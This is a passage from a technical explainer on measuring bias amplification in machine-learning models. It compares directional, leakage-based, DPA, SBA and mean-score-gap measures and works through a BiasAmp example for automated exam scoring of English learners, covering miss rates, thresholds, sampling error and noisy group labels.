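Masking removes the visual cues to gender, so gender has less effect on which objects the network predicts, and A → T falls. But the network still has to predict gender, and the objects in the picture are the main evidence left, so T → A rises. The older measure also rises, so anyone who used it alone would conclude that hiding people's gender had made the object predictions more biased. The 95% confidence intervals for the two kinds of mask overlap, so only the difference between masked and original pictures is reliable.

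For scoring or selection, A → T is the relevant direction. T → A does not apply to an exam scorer, for example, because it outputs a score and does not predict whether the student is an English learner. Wang and Russakovsky argue that there are few good reasons to predict sensitive attributes at all, and that removing such predictions also removes T → A amplification. Measuring A → T still requires knowing each person's group, which is ideally self-reported.

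Reducing amplification in one direction can also increase it in the other. Equalizer, an image-captioning model designed to get gendered words right, reduced T → A amplification. But Wang and Russakovsky found that it increased A → T amplification for some objects, because it identified more women correctly and then added stereotyped objects to their captions.

### Measures that use a second model

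All of these measures depend on labels, but a model can also learn from things that nobody labelled. *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a dataset with equal numbers of men and women cooking. If children appear more often in pictures of women, and also in pictures of cooking, a model may treat a child as a sign of cooking and label too many women as cooks.

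Their measure, now usually known as leakage amplification, estimates how easily somebody could guess a person's gender from the labels or the predictions:

1. Train an auxiliary model, the "attacker", to guess gender from the true labels of each picture. Its accuracy on new pictures is the dataset leakage.
2. Flip true labels at random until they are only as accurate as the model's predictions, and measure the leakage again. Wang, Zhao and colleagues match the two on the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms.
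3. Train another attacker to guess gender from the model's outputs. Its accuracy is the model leakage.
4. Subtract the adjusted dataset leakage from the model leakage.

On COCO, attackers guessed gender correctly 60.5% of the time from the adjusted labels and 70.5% from the network's outputs, an amplification of 9.9 points (the percentages are rounded). Wang, Zhao and colleagues then discarded pictures until men and women appeared almost equally often with each object. After that, attackers using the true labels were right only 53.2% of the time, where chance is 50%, but the amplification was 10.4 points. On imSitu it was 20.5 points before balancing and 21.6 after. Part of the measured amplification may come from the procedure, because the attackers had numerical outputs from the network but only yes-or-no labels from the dataset, and numbers can carry more information about gender even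 if the final decisions do not.

Adding random errors to the human labels also changes the baseline. If a scorer made random yes-or-no errors on 10% of the answers in the made-up test set, it would give the top score to 26% of other students and 13.2% of English learners, shrinking the gap from 16 points to 12.8. Another scorer that was also 90% accurate but kept the 16-point gap would have no bias amplification by the exam study's definition, but it would have positive leakage amplification, because random errors would have shrunk the gap. For reporting to schools and families, the human gap seems the more natural baseline, since they want to know whether the machine has widened it. Someone diagnosing the model may care more about whether its errors are systematic.

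The attacker must be trained carefully when a group is rare. If it trains on the whole made-up test set, it does best by guessing "other student" for everybody, which is right 86% of the time. This is true for the raters' scores, Scorer A and Scorer B, so the measured amplification is zero in every case. Wang, Zhao and colleagues avoided this by giving their attackers equal numbers of men and women, but with a rare group that leaves very few examples. For a single yes-or-no outcome and equal groups, the best possible attacker is right with probability ½ × (1 + the size of the group gap). Training an attacker is then a complicated way to measure the gap, and it doesn't show which group has the higher rate. Leakage is more useful when the model predicts many things at once.

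The result also depends on the attacker. Wang, Zhao and colleagues found that model leakage on COCO ranged from 68.8% with a one-layer attacker to 71.0% with a two-layer one. With a four-layer attacker, it fell from 70.5% to 68.5% when the attacker had only a quarter of the training data. They regard any such figure as a lower bound, since a better attacker might guess more accurately. *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) reports a similar weakness in LIC, a measure for image captions. LIC scores can be inconsistent across sentence encoders, which turn text into numbers. *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) still uses leakage amplification, averaging it over five runs to reduce the randomness.

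Tokas and colleagues' own measure, directional predictability amplification or DPA, separates the two directions. For A → T, one attacker predicts the true outcome from the person's group, and its performance is Ψ_D. Another predicts the model's output from the group, and its performance is Ψ_M. Then

DPA = (Ψ_M − Ψ_D) / (Ψ_M + Ψ_D).

The labels again get random errors to match the model's accuracy. DPA lies between −1 and 1, and the same increase gives a larger value when the original link was weak. An increase from 0 to 0.05 gives 1, while one from 0.90 to 0.95 gives about 0.03. Dividing by the sum also made the result less sensitive to the size of the attacker, both on imSitu and on artificial data.

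DPA can be positive or negative, and it works on balanced data. On a balanced part of imSitu, Tokas and colleagues ranked nine image networks by how strongly the concept of gender influenced their predictions, using a separate technique that examines the networks' internal activity. DPA put the nine in the same order, while the directional measure was zero for all of them. That technique is also an estimate, so the agreement is good evidence for DPA but not conclusive.

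The conflicting values at the start of this section came from a decision tree that predicted people's race in the unbalanced COMPAS data, so they concern the T → A direction. The tree was right only about 69% of the time, and its predictions were less strongly associated with new arrests than the true labels were. The directional measure was therefore negative (−0.078). Random errors at the same rate would have weakened the association even more, so DPA was positive (+0.063).

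DPA is a poor choice for the exam. Few students get the top score, so an attacker that knows only a student's group does best by predicting "not the top score" for everybody. Scorer B gives out more top scores, which makes that guess wrong more often. With accuracy as the performance score, DPA for Scorer B is about −0.04, although the gap has widened by 20 points. With the inverse of the cross-entropy loss, which Tokas and colleagues used, it is practically zero. They recognise the problem and recommend the directional measure for cases like hiring, where rejections far outnumber acceptances. If 50 of 200 men and 25 of 100 women get a job, the data are unbiased under the directional measure but biased under DPA, because the four counts are unequal. DPA also gives no separate result for each group and outcome.

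### Rare pairs and average scores

Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning*, start from a complaint about *Men Also Do Laundry*: its measure gives every pair the same weight, so a few rare pairs with unreliable rates can dominate the result. One remedy is to drop pairs below a minimum count, but that could exclude the very group under study. Another is to weight each pair by its frequency, which in the exam would leave top-scoring English learners with about 0.5% of the weight. Dwivedi and colleagues try both, then propose Scaled Bias Amplification:

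SBA = 1/(|G| |M|) × Σ |predicted share − true share| / √(*n* + ε)

For the exam, the sum runs over each score and each group of students. The shares are the proportion of the group that the model gives that score and the proportion that the raters give it. *n* is the number of test answers from the group, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

Both shares come from the test set, so a difference between training and test data does not distort the result. Dwivedi and colleagues showed this with coloured digits, using colour as a misleading cue. As they strengthened the link between colour and digit in the training data, an ordinary network's accuracy on unbiased test data fell from 82.5% to 25.5%. SBA rose from 0.26 to 1.07, but the multi-attribute measure stayed at about 14.

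The weighting is harder to justify. Dwivedi and colleagues want to stop noisy estimates for rare attributes from dominating the score, but dividing by √*n* gives small groups more weight than equal weighting would. In the made-up test set, an English learner gap counts about 2.4 times as much as the same gap among other students. This helps draw attention to a rare group, but it also magnifies the least reliable estimates. SBA for Scorer B is only about twice that for Scorer A, although B widened the gap five times as much. The score also depends on the size of the test set, since four times as many answers with the same error rates would halve it. Because it uses absolute differences, it is the same whether the scorer takes top scores from English learners or gives them extra ones.

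Exam researchers often compare average scores instead. Wang and colleagues subtract English learners' average score from other students' average score, first using the model's scores and then using the raters'. Their mean score gap (MSG Gap) is the first difference minus the second. With ordinary training, it ranged from 0.003 to 0.028 points across the five questions, on a scale of 0 to 2.

The average score equals the proportion of students with at least 1 point plus the proportion with 2 points. If both measures use the same answers, the mean score gap equals the amount the gap widened in earning at least 1 point plus the amount it widened in earning 2 points. On one question, the mean score gap was 0.0032 and the gap in top scores widened by 0.0073, so the gap in earning at least 1 point must have narrowed by about 0.004. On another, the mean score gap was 0.0279 and the gap in top scores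 widened by only 0.0097, so most of the change came from students near the border between 0 and 1. These are averages over ten seeds. On the first question, the standard deviation of each measure was about as large as the average or larger, so the narrowing may well be noise.

| Measure | Question | Data needed | When a group is rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues' measure | Does a group make up a larger share of the predicted cases than of the true ones? | Training labels and test predictions, with groups | Can have the wrong sign, and may barely register a large widening |
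| Directional, A → T | Do the groups' predicted rates differ more than their true rates? | True and predicted outcomes, with groups | Sign allows for group size, but the rare group's rate comes from few cases |
| Leakage amplification | Do the outputs reveal a person's group more than equally inaccurate labels do? | The same, plus an attacker | Attacker needs equal group sizes, so it has few examples |
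| DPA, A → T | Does a person's group predict the model's outputs better than it predicts equally inaccurate labels? | The same, plus attackers | Mostly reflects the larger group, and can miss a widening if the outcome is also rare |
| Scaled Bias Amplification | How far are predicted rates from true rates, in either direction? | True and predicted outcomes for the test set, with groups | Gives extra weight to the least reliable rates |
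| Mean score gap | Does the difference in average scores grow? | Human and model scores, with groups | Uses every answer, but can hide a loss among the few top scorers |

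## Computing high-score bias amplification step by step

High-score bias amplification, or BiasAmp, measures how much a scoring model widens the gap in high scores between English learners and other students. Computing it requires the student's group, the human score and the model's score for each answer.

### The calculation

Wang and colleagues define the measure in steps that anyone can follow in a spreadsheet:

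1. Choose a threshold τ and call every score of τ or more "high". On the exam's scale of 0 to 2, they set τ at 2.
2. For each group, find the share of answers that the raters scored high (*p*_true) and the share that the model scored high (*p*_pred).
3. Subtract the English learners' rate from the other students' rate, once for the raters and once for the model.
4. Subtract the raters' gap from the model's gap.

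With EL for English learners and NE for other students,

BiasAmp = [*p*_pred(NE) − *p*_pred(EL)] − [*p*_true(NE) − *p*_true(EL)].

"True" means only that human raters gave the score. This example uses a made-up test set of 1,000 English learners and 6,000 other students, which is close to the exam's mix.

| | English learners | Other students |
|---|---|---|
| High from the raters and from the model | 60 | 1,680 |
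| High from the raters only (missed) | 20 | 120 |
| High from the model only (upgraded) | 8 | 150 |
| High from neither | 912 | 4,050 |
| Total | 1,000 | 6,000 |

The raters gave a high score to 80 English learners (0.080) and 1,800 other students (0.300), a gap of 0.220. The model gave a high score to 68 English learners (0.068) and 1,830 other students (0.305), a gap of 0.237. BiasAmp is 0.237 − 0.220 = 0.017, or 1.7 percentage points. Accuracy does not reveal this amplification, since the model agrees with the raters on whether a score is high for 97.2% of English learners and 95.5% of other students.

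The directional measure by Wang and Russakovsky gives 0.0085 for the same counts, half of BiasAmp. It averages the rise in the other students' rate (0.005) and the fall in the English learners' rate (0.012). These two changes add up to BiasAmp because they use the same four rates, subtracted in a different order. Counting "not high" as a second outcome doesn't change the average, because it doubles both the sum and the number of terms. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) averages in this way. The directional measure is half of BiasAmp only if the raters give other students high scores at a higher rate. If English learners had the higher rate, the two measures would have opposite signs.

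### Which errors widen the gap

BiasAmp depends only on the answers where the model and the raters disagree. Let FP be the share of a whole group that the model upgrades, and FN the share of the whole group that earned a high score and did not get one from the model. The model's high scores consist of the ones it shares with the raters plus its upgrades. The raters' high scores consist of the same shared ones plus the model's misses. The shared part cancels, so for either group

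*p*_pred − *p*_true = FP − FN.

Putting this into the definition gives

BiasAmp = (FP_NE − FN_NE) − (FP_EL − FN_EL) = (FP_NE − FP_EL) + (FN_EL − FN_NE).

In the example, FP is 150/6,000 = 0.025 for other students and 8/1,000 = 0.008 for English learners. FN is 0.020 for both groups. BiasAmp is therefore 0.017 + 0 = 0.017, and the gap widens only because other students receive upgrades at a higher rate.

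Wang and colleagues expect both brackets to be positive because a model that learned mainly from other students should upgrade those students more often and miss more English learners who earned high scores. They may well be right, but either bracket alone can widen the gap. They report only the total for each question, so their results do not show whether English learners lost high scores they had earned or other students gained high scores they had not earned.

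### Why the miss rate belongs beside BiasAmp

FN is 0.020 in both groups, but the model misses 25% of the English learners who earned a high score (20 of 80) and 6.7% of the other students who did (120 of 1,800). FN equals the miss rate multiplied by the group's rate of high scores, so a group with few high scorers can have a high miss rate and a small FN. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) makes the general point that a metric for comparing groups should barely depend on how common the outcome is in each, so the miss rate is a suitable metric here and FN is not.

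The same arithmetic limits how much a model can add to BiasAmp by missing top-scoring English learners. On the median California question, missing all of them would add less than 0.04, and missing a quarter would add about 0.009.

Upgrades can also hide misses, for example if the model still misses 20 English learners but upgrades more of the other English learners, while its scores for students outside the group stay the same.

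| English learners upgraded | English learners the model scores high | Gap in predictions | BiasAmp | Miss rate, English learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 68 | 0.237 | +0.017 | 25% |
| 20 | 80 | 0.225 | +0.005 | 25% |
| 25 | 85 | 0.220 | 0 | 25% |
| 30 | 90 | 0.215 | −0.005 | 25% |

With 20 upgrades, English learners get as many high scores as the raters gave them, but a quarter of those scores go to the wrong students, and the 20 who earned a high score and lost it still don't have one. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raised the same objection to comparing acceptance rates, which can match while a system accepts qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other. They add that this can happen naturally when one group has little or no training data, as with English learners on this exam. Their alternative, equal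 opportunity, requires the same true positive rate (one minus the miss rate) in both groups. The example fails this test in every row of the table, with a true positive rate of 75% for English learners and 93.3% for other students.

On one exam question, Wang and colleagues got a BiasAmp of −0.0014 after adding synthetic answers to the training data. They took this to mean that the model no longer under-predicted high-scoring English learners, but it could equally mean that upgrades now balanced the misses. Their list of measures includes no miss rate for either group, so their claim remains unconfirmed.

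The miss rate cannot replace BiasAmp, though. If the model in the example missed nobody and still upgraded 8 English learners and 150 other students, both miss rates would be zero and BiasAmp would again be 0.017.

*The many dimensions of algorithmic fairness in educational applications* (Loukina, Madnani and Zechner, 2019) draws a similar distinction for automated scoring. It separates the overall score difference (whether the model's scores run above or below the raters' for a group) from the conditional score difference (whether the model's scores differ between groups among people with the same human score). The paper tests both on a spoken-English exam with a deliberately unfair model, which predicted scores only from the speaker's native country and the country where the test took place. Native language alone explained 0.2% of the variance in that model's errors, but it explained a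 further 20.7% beyond what the human score explained. A model that gives everyone roughly the average score for their nationality can match the group averages while scoring individuals wrongly. BiasAmp also fails to detect individual errors that leave group rates unchanged. A scorer that ignored the answers and gave a high score to a random 8% of English learners and 30% of other students would have a BiasAmp of about zero, with miss rates of 92% and 70%.

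### Zero is not quite neutral

It is tempting to treat a BiasAmp of zero as the mark of an even-handed model, but random errors narrow the gap, as the previous section's example showed. The same happens whenever a model makes errors at the same rates in both groups. Let *m* be the miss rate and *f* the share of lower-scoring answers that the model upgrades. A group's predicted rate is then *p*_true × (1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*_true) × *f*, and subtracting one group from the other gives

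BiasAmp = −(*m* + *f*) × (gap in the human scores).

In the example, the other students' rates are *m* = 6.7% and *f* = 150/4,200 = 3.6%. At those rates, the model would miss about 5 English learners and upgrade about 33, and BiasAmp would be about −0.023. The observed BiasAmp of +0.017 is 0.040 higher.

Loukina and colleagues saw this narrowing in a simulated model built from the human scores plus random noise, so it had no information about native language. It still under-scored German speakers, who had the highest average, by 0.13 standard deviations, and over-scored Japanese speakers, who had the lowest, by 0.11. When they compared samples with identical distributions of human scores, the differences fell below 0.02.

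The −0.023 is only a rough benchmark for the exam. Answers below the top score include both 0s and 1s, and a model is presumably more likely to turn a 1 into a 2 than a 0 into a 2. If English learners have more 0s, they will get fewer upgrades even from a model that scores equally good answers the same way for both groups. Comparing upgrades only among answers with a human score of 1 removes most of this problem.

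### Choosing the threshold

The threshold τ defines which scores count as high and is separate from the decision threshold described earlier. The exam scorer picks the most likely of the three scores, so Wang and colleagues had no decision threshold to set. Comparing the total number of high scores from the model and the raters is still useful. In the example, the model gives 1,898 high scores and the raters gave 1,880, so the gap widens mainly because the model distributes high scores differently between the two groups. If the totals matched exactly, any rise in the other students' rate would come with a fall six times as large in the English learners' rate, because there are six times as many other students.

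A three-point scale allows two values of τ, and BiasAmp differs greatly between them. The two BiasAmp values add up to the mean score gap, as the previous section showed, so subtracting the published value from the gap gives the unpublished one for each question.

| Question | Mean score gap | BiasAmp at τ = 2 | Implied BiasAmp at τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0279 | 0.0097 | 0.0182 |
| 2 | 0.0125 | 0.0132 | −0.0007 |
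| 3 | 0.0032 | 0.0073 | −0.0041 |
| 4 | 0.0140 | 0.0156 | −0.0016 |
| 5 | 0.0134 | 0.0135 | −0.0001 |

The gap widened on all five questions at the top score, but on only one at 1 point or more. Someone using τ = 1 would therefore have reported no consistent amplification from the same models. Except on Question 1, the pattern fits the idea that amplification occurs where English learners are rarest.

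The top score is worth examining because the training data are scarcest there. However, it is also the threshold that the fewest English learners reach, so its rates are the least reliable. The safest course is to choose τ before seeing any results and to report results for the other value as well, which takes no extra work.

### Percentage points or percent of the gap

Wang and colleagues report BiasAmp values from 0.0073 to 0.0156, with a mean of 0.0119. They also express the widening as a share of the existing gap, about 3.4% to 9.0%. In the worked example, the gap widens by 0.017, which is 7.7% of the existing gap of 0.220.

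Tokas and colleagues argue for relative measures because they consider it worse to create a bias where there was none than to add the same amount to a large one. But a relative figure can become very large when the existing gap is small. If the raters' gap had been 0.020 instead of 0.220, the same widening would have been 85%. With no gap, the percentage is undefined. In health research, *Quantifying Inequalities in Childhood Immunization Using Summary Measures of Health Inequality* compared 16 measures across 92 countries and found relative ones more sensitive to small numbers. Reviews in that field typically recommend giving both absolute and relative measures, according to *Impact of Selective Evidence Presentation on Judgments of Health Inequality Trends*, yet many studies give only the relative one.

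Neither figure describes the loss to the rare group very well. In the example, English learners go from 80 high scores to 68, a drop of 15%, while other students gain 1.7%. On the median California question, a net loss of one percentage point would remove more than a quarter of English learners' top scores. The share of high scores lost is much more alarming than 7.7% of a gap, and more useful to a school.

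Ratios between groups can mislead too. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes a loan dataset on which an adjustment to the model brought the ratio of predicted default rates from 2.778 to 0.973, close to the ideal of 1, but only because the adjusted model predicted default for about 40% of borrowers at every income level. On an agricultural dataset, the ratio came within 5% of parity while the difference between groups tripled. The simplest protection is to print the four underlying rates (here 0.080, 0.300, 0.068 and 0.305) and the two miss rates, so that readers can make their own comparisons.

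### Which human scores to use as the reference

Bias amplification means a wider gap than the one in the data, but "the data" could mean either the answers the model learned from or the answers used to test it. In one place, Wang and colleagues describe their reference as the gap in the training data, but elsewhere they compare human and model scores, which suggests they used the test answers.

Earlier papers also differ in which data they use. Zhao and colleagues use the training labels. Wang and Russakovsky take only the direction of the bias from the training set and compute every rate on the test set. Hall and colleagues take both the label rates and the prediction rates from the test set.

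With very large random samples the choice would hardly matter. With a small training set it matters a lot, as splitting the calculation shows:

(model gap − training gap) = (model gap − test gap) + (test gap − training gap).

The model's errors on the test answers determine the first term on the right, and the identity above applies to it. The other term is the difference between two samples of students. A scorer that agreed with the raters on every test answer would have a BiasAmp against the training labels equal to that difference, rather than zero.

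The difference can easily exceed the effect. The exam's reduced training sets hold about 200 answers from English learners. For a true rate of 3.76%, the standard error (the typical distance between an estimate from a sample and the true rate) is

√(0.0376 × 0.9624 / 200) ≈ 0.013.

The mean BiasAmp in the study is 0.0119. One would expect about eight top scores among the English learners in the training set, but five or eleven would not be unusual. The estimate for other students also has error. If their true rate were 20%, the standard error of the gap between the two groups would be about 0.018, more than any of the five BiasAmp values. If all ten training runs used the same 1% sample, this error would be the same in every run, so averaging over seeds would not reduce it.

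These figures assume simple random sampling. Wang and colleagues used a stratified split, which preserves the proportions of chosen categories, but they do not say which ones. If they stratified by group and score together, the training rates would match those in the full data almost exactly, and the problem would largely disappear.

Using test labels avoids the question because the raters and the model then score the same answers. An unusual batch of test students shifts the raters' gap and the model's gap together, so only disagreements between the raters and the model affect the measured amplification. The test set also has sampling error, but the set is much larger here, with roughly 30,000 answers per question.

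One fair argument for using training labels as the baseline is that the training sample's gap can differ from the real one by chance. If the sample contained five top-scoring English learners instead of eight, its gap would be about 1.4 points wider than the real one. A model that reproduced that gap exactly would show a BiasAmp of 0.014 against the test labels, even though it had not amplified the gap in its training data. For a school, the scorer would still have widened the gap. A researcher who wants to attribute the widening to the training method should report the training gap too.

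Training labels no longer work as a reference once someone adds data to correct the bias. Adding 20 top-scoring answers from English learners, as Wang and colleagues did in their comparisons, would raise that group's top-score rate in the training set from about 4% to 12%. The training gap would shrink by about 8 points, so a model with unchanged predictions would appear to amplify bias by an extra 0.08. Their published values after adding data all lie between −0.0014 and 0.0223, so they almost certainly kept the reference fixed.

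## How many test cases from the rare group are needed

Even a large test set can show little about a rare group if it contains few answers from that group. Most of the small questions in Wang and colleagues' data have ten or fewer top-scoring answers from English learners. A test set made from 20% of the responses would typically contain at most three of these answers. A miss rate based on three cases can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

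A test that small can make a model look better or worse than it is. A model with a true miss rate of 25% would get all three answers right 42% of the time and appear to have no problem. A model with a true miss rate of 6.7%, the rate for other students in the worked example, would miss at least one of the three 19% of the time, giving a measured miss rate of 33% or more.

### Scarce answers in training, plentiful answers in testing

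This is why Wang and colleagues shrank only the training data of their five large questions and kept the test sets at full size. The five questions have between 713 and 3,658 top-scoring answers from English learners. These are probably totals for each question rather than test-set counts, because they come to 2.4% to 12.2% of roughly 30,000 English learners, which fits the median of 3.76% across all questions. They would be 16% to 81% of the 4,500 or so English learners in a test set, which is not rare. If they are totals, each test set holds about 107 to 549 top-scoring answers from English learners.

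The standard error of a miss rate *m* measured on *k* cases is √(*m*(1 − *m*)/*k*). At a true miss rate of 25%, the 95% margin (1.96 standard errors) is about 8 percentage points with 107 cases and 4 points with 549. Either margin is small enough to tell 25% from 6.7%.

A few unusual test answers therefore cannot decide the result, but the design assumes that small questions behave like large ones with most of their training data removed. A testing company with only 200 answers from English learners also can't copy this design. The best it can do is cross-validation, which means splitting the answers into five parts, training five models that each leave out one part, and testing each model on the part it left out. The test then includes all ten top-scoring answers instead of two or three, but ten is still very few.

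### The standard error of a bias amplification figure

To find the sampling error of BiasAmp, give each test answer a value: +1 if the model upgraded it to a high score, −1 if the model missed a high score, and 0 if the model and the raters agree. The average of these values in a group is its predicted rate minus its true rate, or FP − FN. The variance of a single value is FP + FN − (FP − FN)², and the squared term is usually negligible, so for a group with *n* test answers

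standard error of (predicted rate − true rate) ≈ √((FP + FN)/*n*).

In the worked example with 1,000 English learners and 6,000 other students, the standard error is √(0.028/1,000) ≈ 0.0053 for English learners and √(0.045/6,000) ≈ 0.0027 for the others. BiasAmp is the difference between the two groups, so their squared standard errors add, which gives BiasAmp a standard error of about 0.0060. The 95% interval around the measured 0.017 is about 0.005 to 0.029, so the widening is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

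This calculation relies on the raters and the model scoring the same answers. Someone who treated the four rates as coming from separate samples would get a standard error of 0.0144 and mistake the 0.017 for noise.

English learners make up a seventh of this test set but account for almost 80% of the squared standard error. Adding unlimited answers from other students would reduce the standard error only from 0.0060 to 0.0053.

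Wang and colleagues' accuracy figures give a rough upper limit for the exam, even without FP and FN for each group. If the model is about as accurate for English learners as overall, FP + FN in either group cannot exceed the overall error rate. The table assumes 4,500 English learners and 25,500 other students in each test set.

| Question | Overall error rate | BiasAmp | Upper limit on standard error | BiasAmp in standard errors |
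|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8% | 0.0097 | 0.0051 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 5.7% | 0.0132 | 0.0039 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 8.7% | 0.0073 | 0.0048 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 11.3% | 0.0156 | 0.0054 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 8.5% | 0.0135 | 0.0047 | 2.9 |

In this pessimistic calculation, the choice of test students could explain the widening on Questions 1 and 3, but not on the others. The true standard errors are smaller, because the calculation counts confusing a 0 with a 1 as an error, although this does not affect BiasAmp at the top score. The average widening of 0.0119 is about 2.5 standard errors from zero even if the sampling errors on all five questions were perfectly correlated, so the choice of test students is unlikely to explain the overall result. A larger test set would not reduce the separate error that comes from differences between training runs.

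### How many answers a given precision requires

Rearranging the formula gives the number of answers needed for a target margin. With the worked example's error rates and six other students for every English learner, the required number of English learners is 0.0355 × (1.96/margin)².

| 95% margin on BiasAmp | English learners in the test set | Of whom top-scoring (8%) | All test answers |
|---|---|---|---|
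| ±2 points | 340 | 27 | 2,400 |
| ±1 point | 1,360 | 109 | 9,500 |
| ±0.5 points | 5,460 | 436 | 38,200 |
| ±0.25 points | 21,800 | 1,750 | 152,700 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many answers. Detecting an effect reliably takes more data than the margin suggests, because the true effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors for an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 0.05 level. A widening of 0.0119 then needs about 2,000 English learners in the test set, and a widening of 0.0073 needs about 5,200. With only 200, the widening would have to be about 0.037, three times the exam's average, to be detected this reliably. A non-significant result on a question that few English learners answered is therefore very weak evidence that the scorer is fair.

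Larger differences in miss rates take fewer test cases to detect. A test set with about 30 top-scoring English learners has an 80% chance of showing that a miss rate of 25% is worse than the 6.7% for other students. On the median exam question, finding 30 top scorers still takes about 800 English learners. Estimating the 25% to within 5 percentage points takes about 290 top scorers, or 7,700 English learners.

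The miss rate only concerns answers that the raters scored high, so extra answers from the rare subgroup can help measure it if they are a random sample of that subgroup's high-scoring answers. BiasAmp also depends on how common high scores are in each group, so adding high-scoring answers distorts it. Weighting each answer by one divided by its probability of selection corrects this, but only if that probability is known.

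Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, drew samples from a large set of user-rated chatbot responses, making rejected responses about twice as likely to appear. When the analysis ignored this selection, larger samples did not remove the bias in the average rating, and the 95% intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time.

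### Resampling the test set by group

The bootstrap estimates sampling error by drawing new test sets from the existing one. For the worked example:

1. Keep each answer's group, human score and model score together in one row.
2. Draw 1,000 rows with replacement from the English learners' rows and 6,000 from the other students' rows, so that some answers appear several times and others not at all.
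3. Compute BiasAmp, the miss rates and anything else of interest on the new set.
4. Repeat a few thousand times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results form a 95% interval.

Drawing from each group separately keeps the number of English learners fixed. Drawing whole rows preserves the link between the two scores, which is why the standard error is 0.0060 instead of 0.0144. The method also works for figures with no simple formula, such as the widening as a percentage of the original gap. If the same students answered several questions, the analyst should draw students instead of answers, because one student's answers are not independent.

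The bootstrap cannot make up for too little data, though. If a test set holds three top-scoring English learners and the model scores all of them correctly, every resample will contain only correct scores, and the interval for the miss rate will run from 0 to 0.

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) shows the same problem in census data on income. For a group of two people, the bootstrap interval for the difference in favourable predictions was −0.204 to −0.192. The standard large-sample formula gave the same result, which is far too narrow for a sample of two. A Bayesian method gave −0.190 to 0.488, which better reflects the uncertainty.

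Ferrara and colleagues' Bayesian method starts with a flat prior, which treats every possible set of rates as equally likely, and updates it with the observed counts. When three out of three scores are correct, a flat prior on the miss rate gives a 95% interval of about 0.6% to 60%. They recommend the method whenever any count is below 30, although their own results hardly changed once the cut-off reached 10.

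In the worked example, the model upgraded only eight English learners, so the rule calls for the Bayesian method, which gives BiasAmp an uncertainty of 0.0061, practically the same as before. The choice of method matters mainly for very small groups, where the choice of prior also matters. For the group of two, one prior based on the training data changed the interval to [−0.236, 0.037].

Ferrara and colleagues calculate the smallest group that could show a significant disadvantage. If a model gives 90% of the population an unfavourable prediction, the group needs at least 35 members, even if all of them receive unfavourable predictions. The same minimum would apply to an exam question on which the model gives only a tenth of all students the top score.

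Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that verifying fairness for small groups is a moral problem as well as a statistical one, and evaluate a proposal that uses simple hypothesis tests. One worry about such tests is that a model can pass for a group just because the group is small. An interval is better to report, since readers can see that a range of 0.6% to 60% is too wide to support a conclusion.

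### Measures that noise inflates

An analyst comparing ten language backgrounds usually wants one number for the overall disparity, such as the variance of the groups' accuracy or the largest gap between any two. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) showed in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* that common measures like these overestimate the disparity on average, especially when groups are small.

For the variance the excess has an exact formula. If σ_k is the standard error for group *k*, then

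expected variance of the measured rates = variance of the true rates + average of σ_k².

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time in each of 100 groups, and each group has 50 test cases. The true variance between groups is zero, but each measured accuracy has a squared standard error of 0.8 × 0.2/50 = 0.0032, so the measured accuracies will typically have a standard deviation of about 5.7 percentage points. Someone could mistake this spread for unfairness and retrain the model, perhaps making it worse for everybody.

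Lum and colleagues correct the variance by subtracting the average estimated σ_k², and report zero if the result is negative. The bootstrap needs a second correction because resampling adds more noise to every group. In their simulations with 100 groups, the 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true value 0% to 15% of the time with no correction, 0% to 68% with one, and 93% to 99.7% with both.

In the census income data, a classifier's true positive rate seemed to differ clearly by race and by age, but after both corrections, the intervals for these differences included zero. There was too little data to show a difference, but the classifier may still treat the groups unequally.

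BiasAmp compares two groups and keeps its sign, so sampling error is as likely to push it up as down, and the errors cancel over many test sets. Taking the absolute value inflates the average because it turns downward errors into upward ones. Suppose a scorer has a true BiasAmp of zero, and the test set has 200 English learners, 1,200 other students and the worked example's error rates. Over many such test sets, the signed figure would average zero, but its absolute value would average about 0.011, almost as large as the exam's average BiasAmp. The measures in *Men Also Do Laundry* and Scaled Bias Amplification both use absolute values, so they need a correction for this inflation in small samples.

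Worst-group figures have the same weakness, because the group that looks worst often does so partly by chance. If ten groups each had 30 top scorers and a true miss rate of 10%, the highest measured miss rate among them would average about 19%. The signed difference also becomes inflated if someone tests many questions and reports only those on which the gap widened.

### When the group labels are guesses

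All of this assumes the analyst knows who belongs to the rare group. Schools record English-learner status, but many other organisations have to guess people's group from their name, address or writing style.

If the mistakes are random, they shrink the measured difference between the groups. *Noise-tolerant fair classification* (Lamy, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) proved that the difference between two group averages is multiplied by 1 − α − β. In the exam, α would be the share of recorded English learners who are really other students, and β the share of recorded other students who are really English learners. BiasAmp is one such difference minus another, so it is multiplied by the same factor. With α at 10% and β at 2%, a BiasAmp of 0.017 would be measured as 0.015.

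When even a small share of the majority is mislabeled as belonging to a rare group, those people can make up a large part of the group's recorded members. Suppose the records wrongly list 1% of the other students in the worked example, chosen at random, as English learners. That adds 60 students, of whom about 18 have high scores. Nearly a fifth of the recorded high-scoring English learners would then not be English learners, and the miss rate would appear to be about 22% instead of 25%.

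Group-labeling mistakes can distort BiasAmp much more when they correlate with the model's errors. Suppose the model missed 120 high-scoring students who are not English learners, and 60 of them write like English learners. If an analyst guesses English-learner status from the writing and mislabels those 60, BiasAmp rises from 0.017 to 0.083, even though more than 99% of the group labels are correct.

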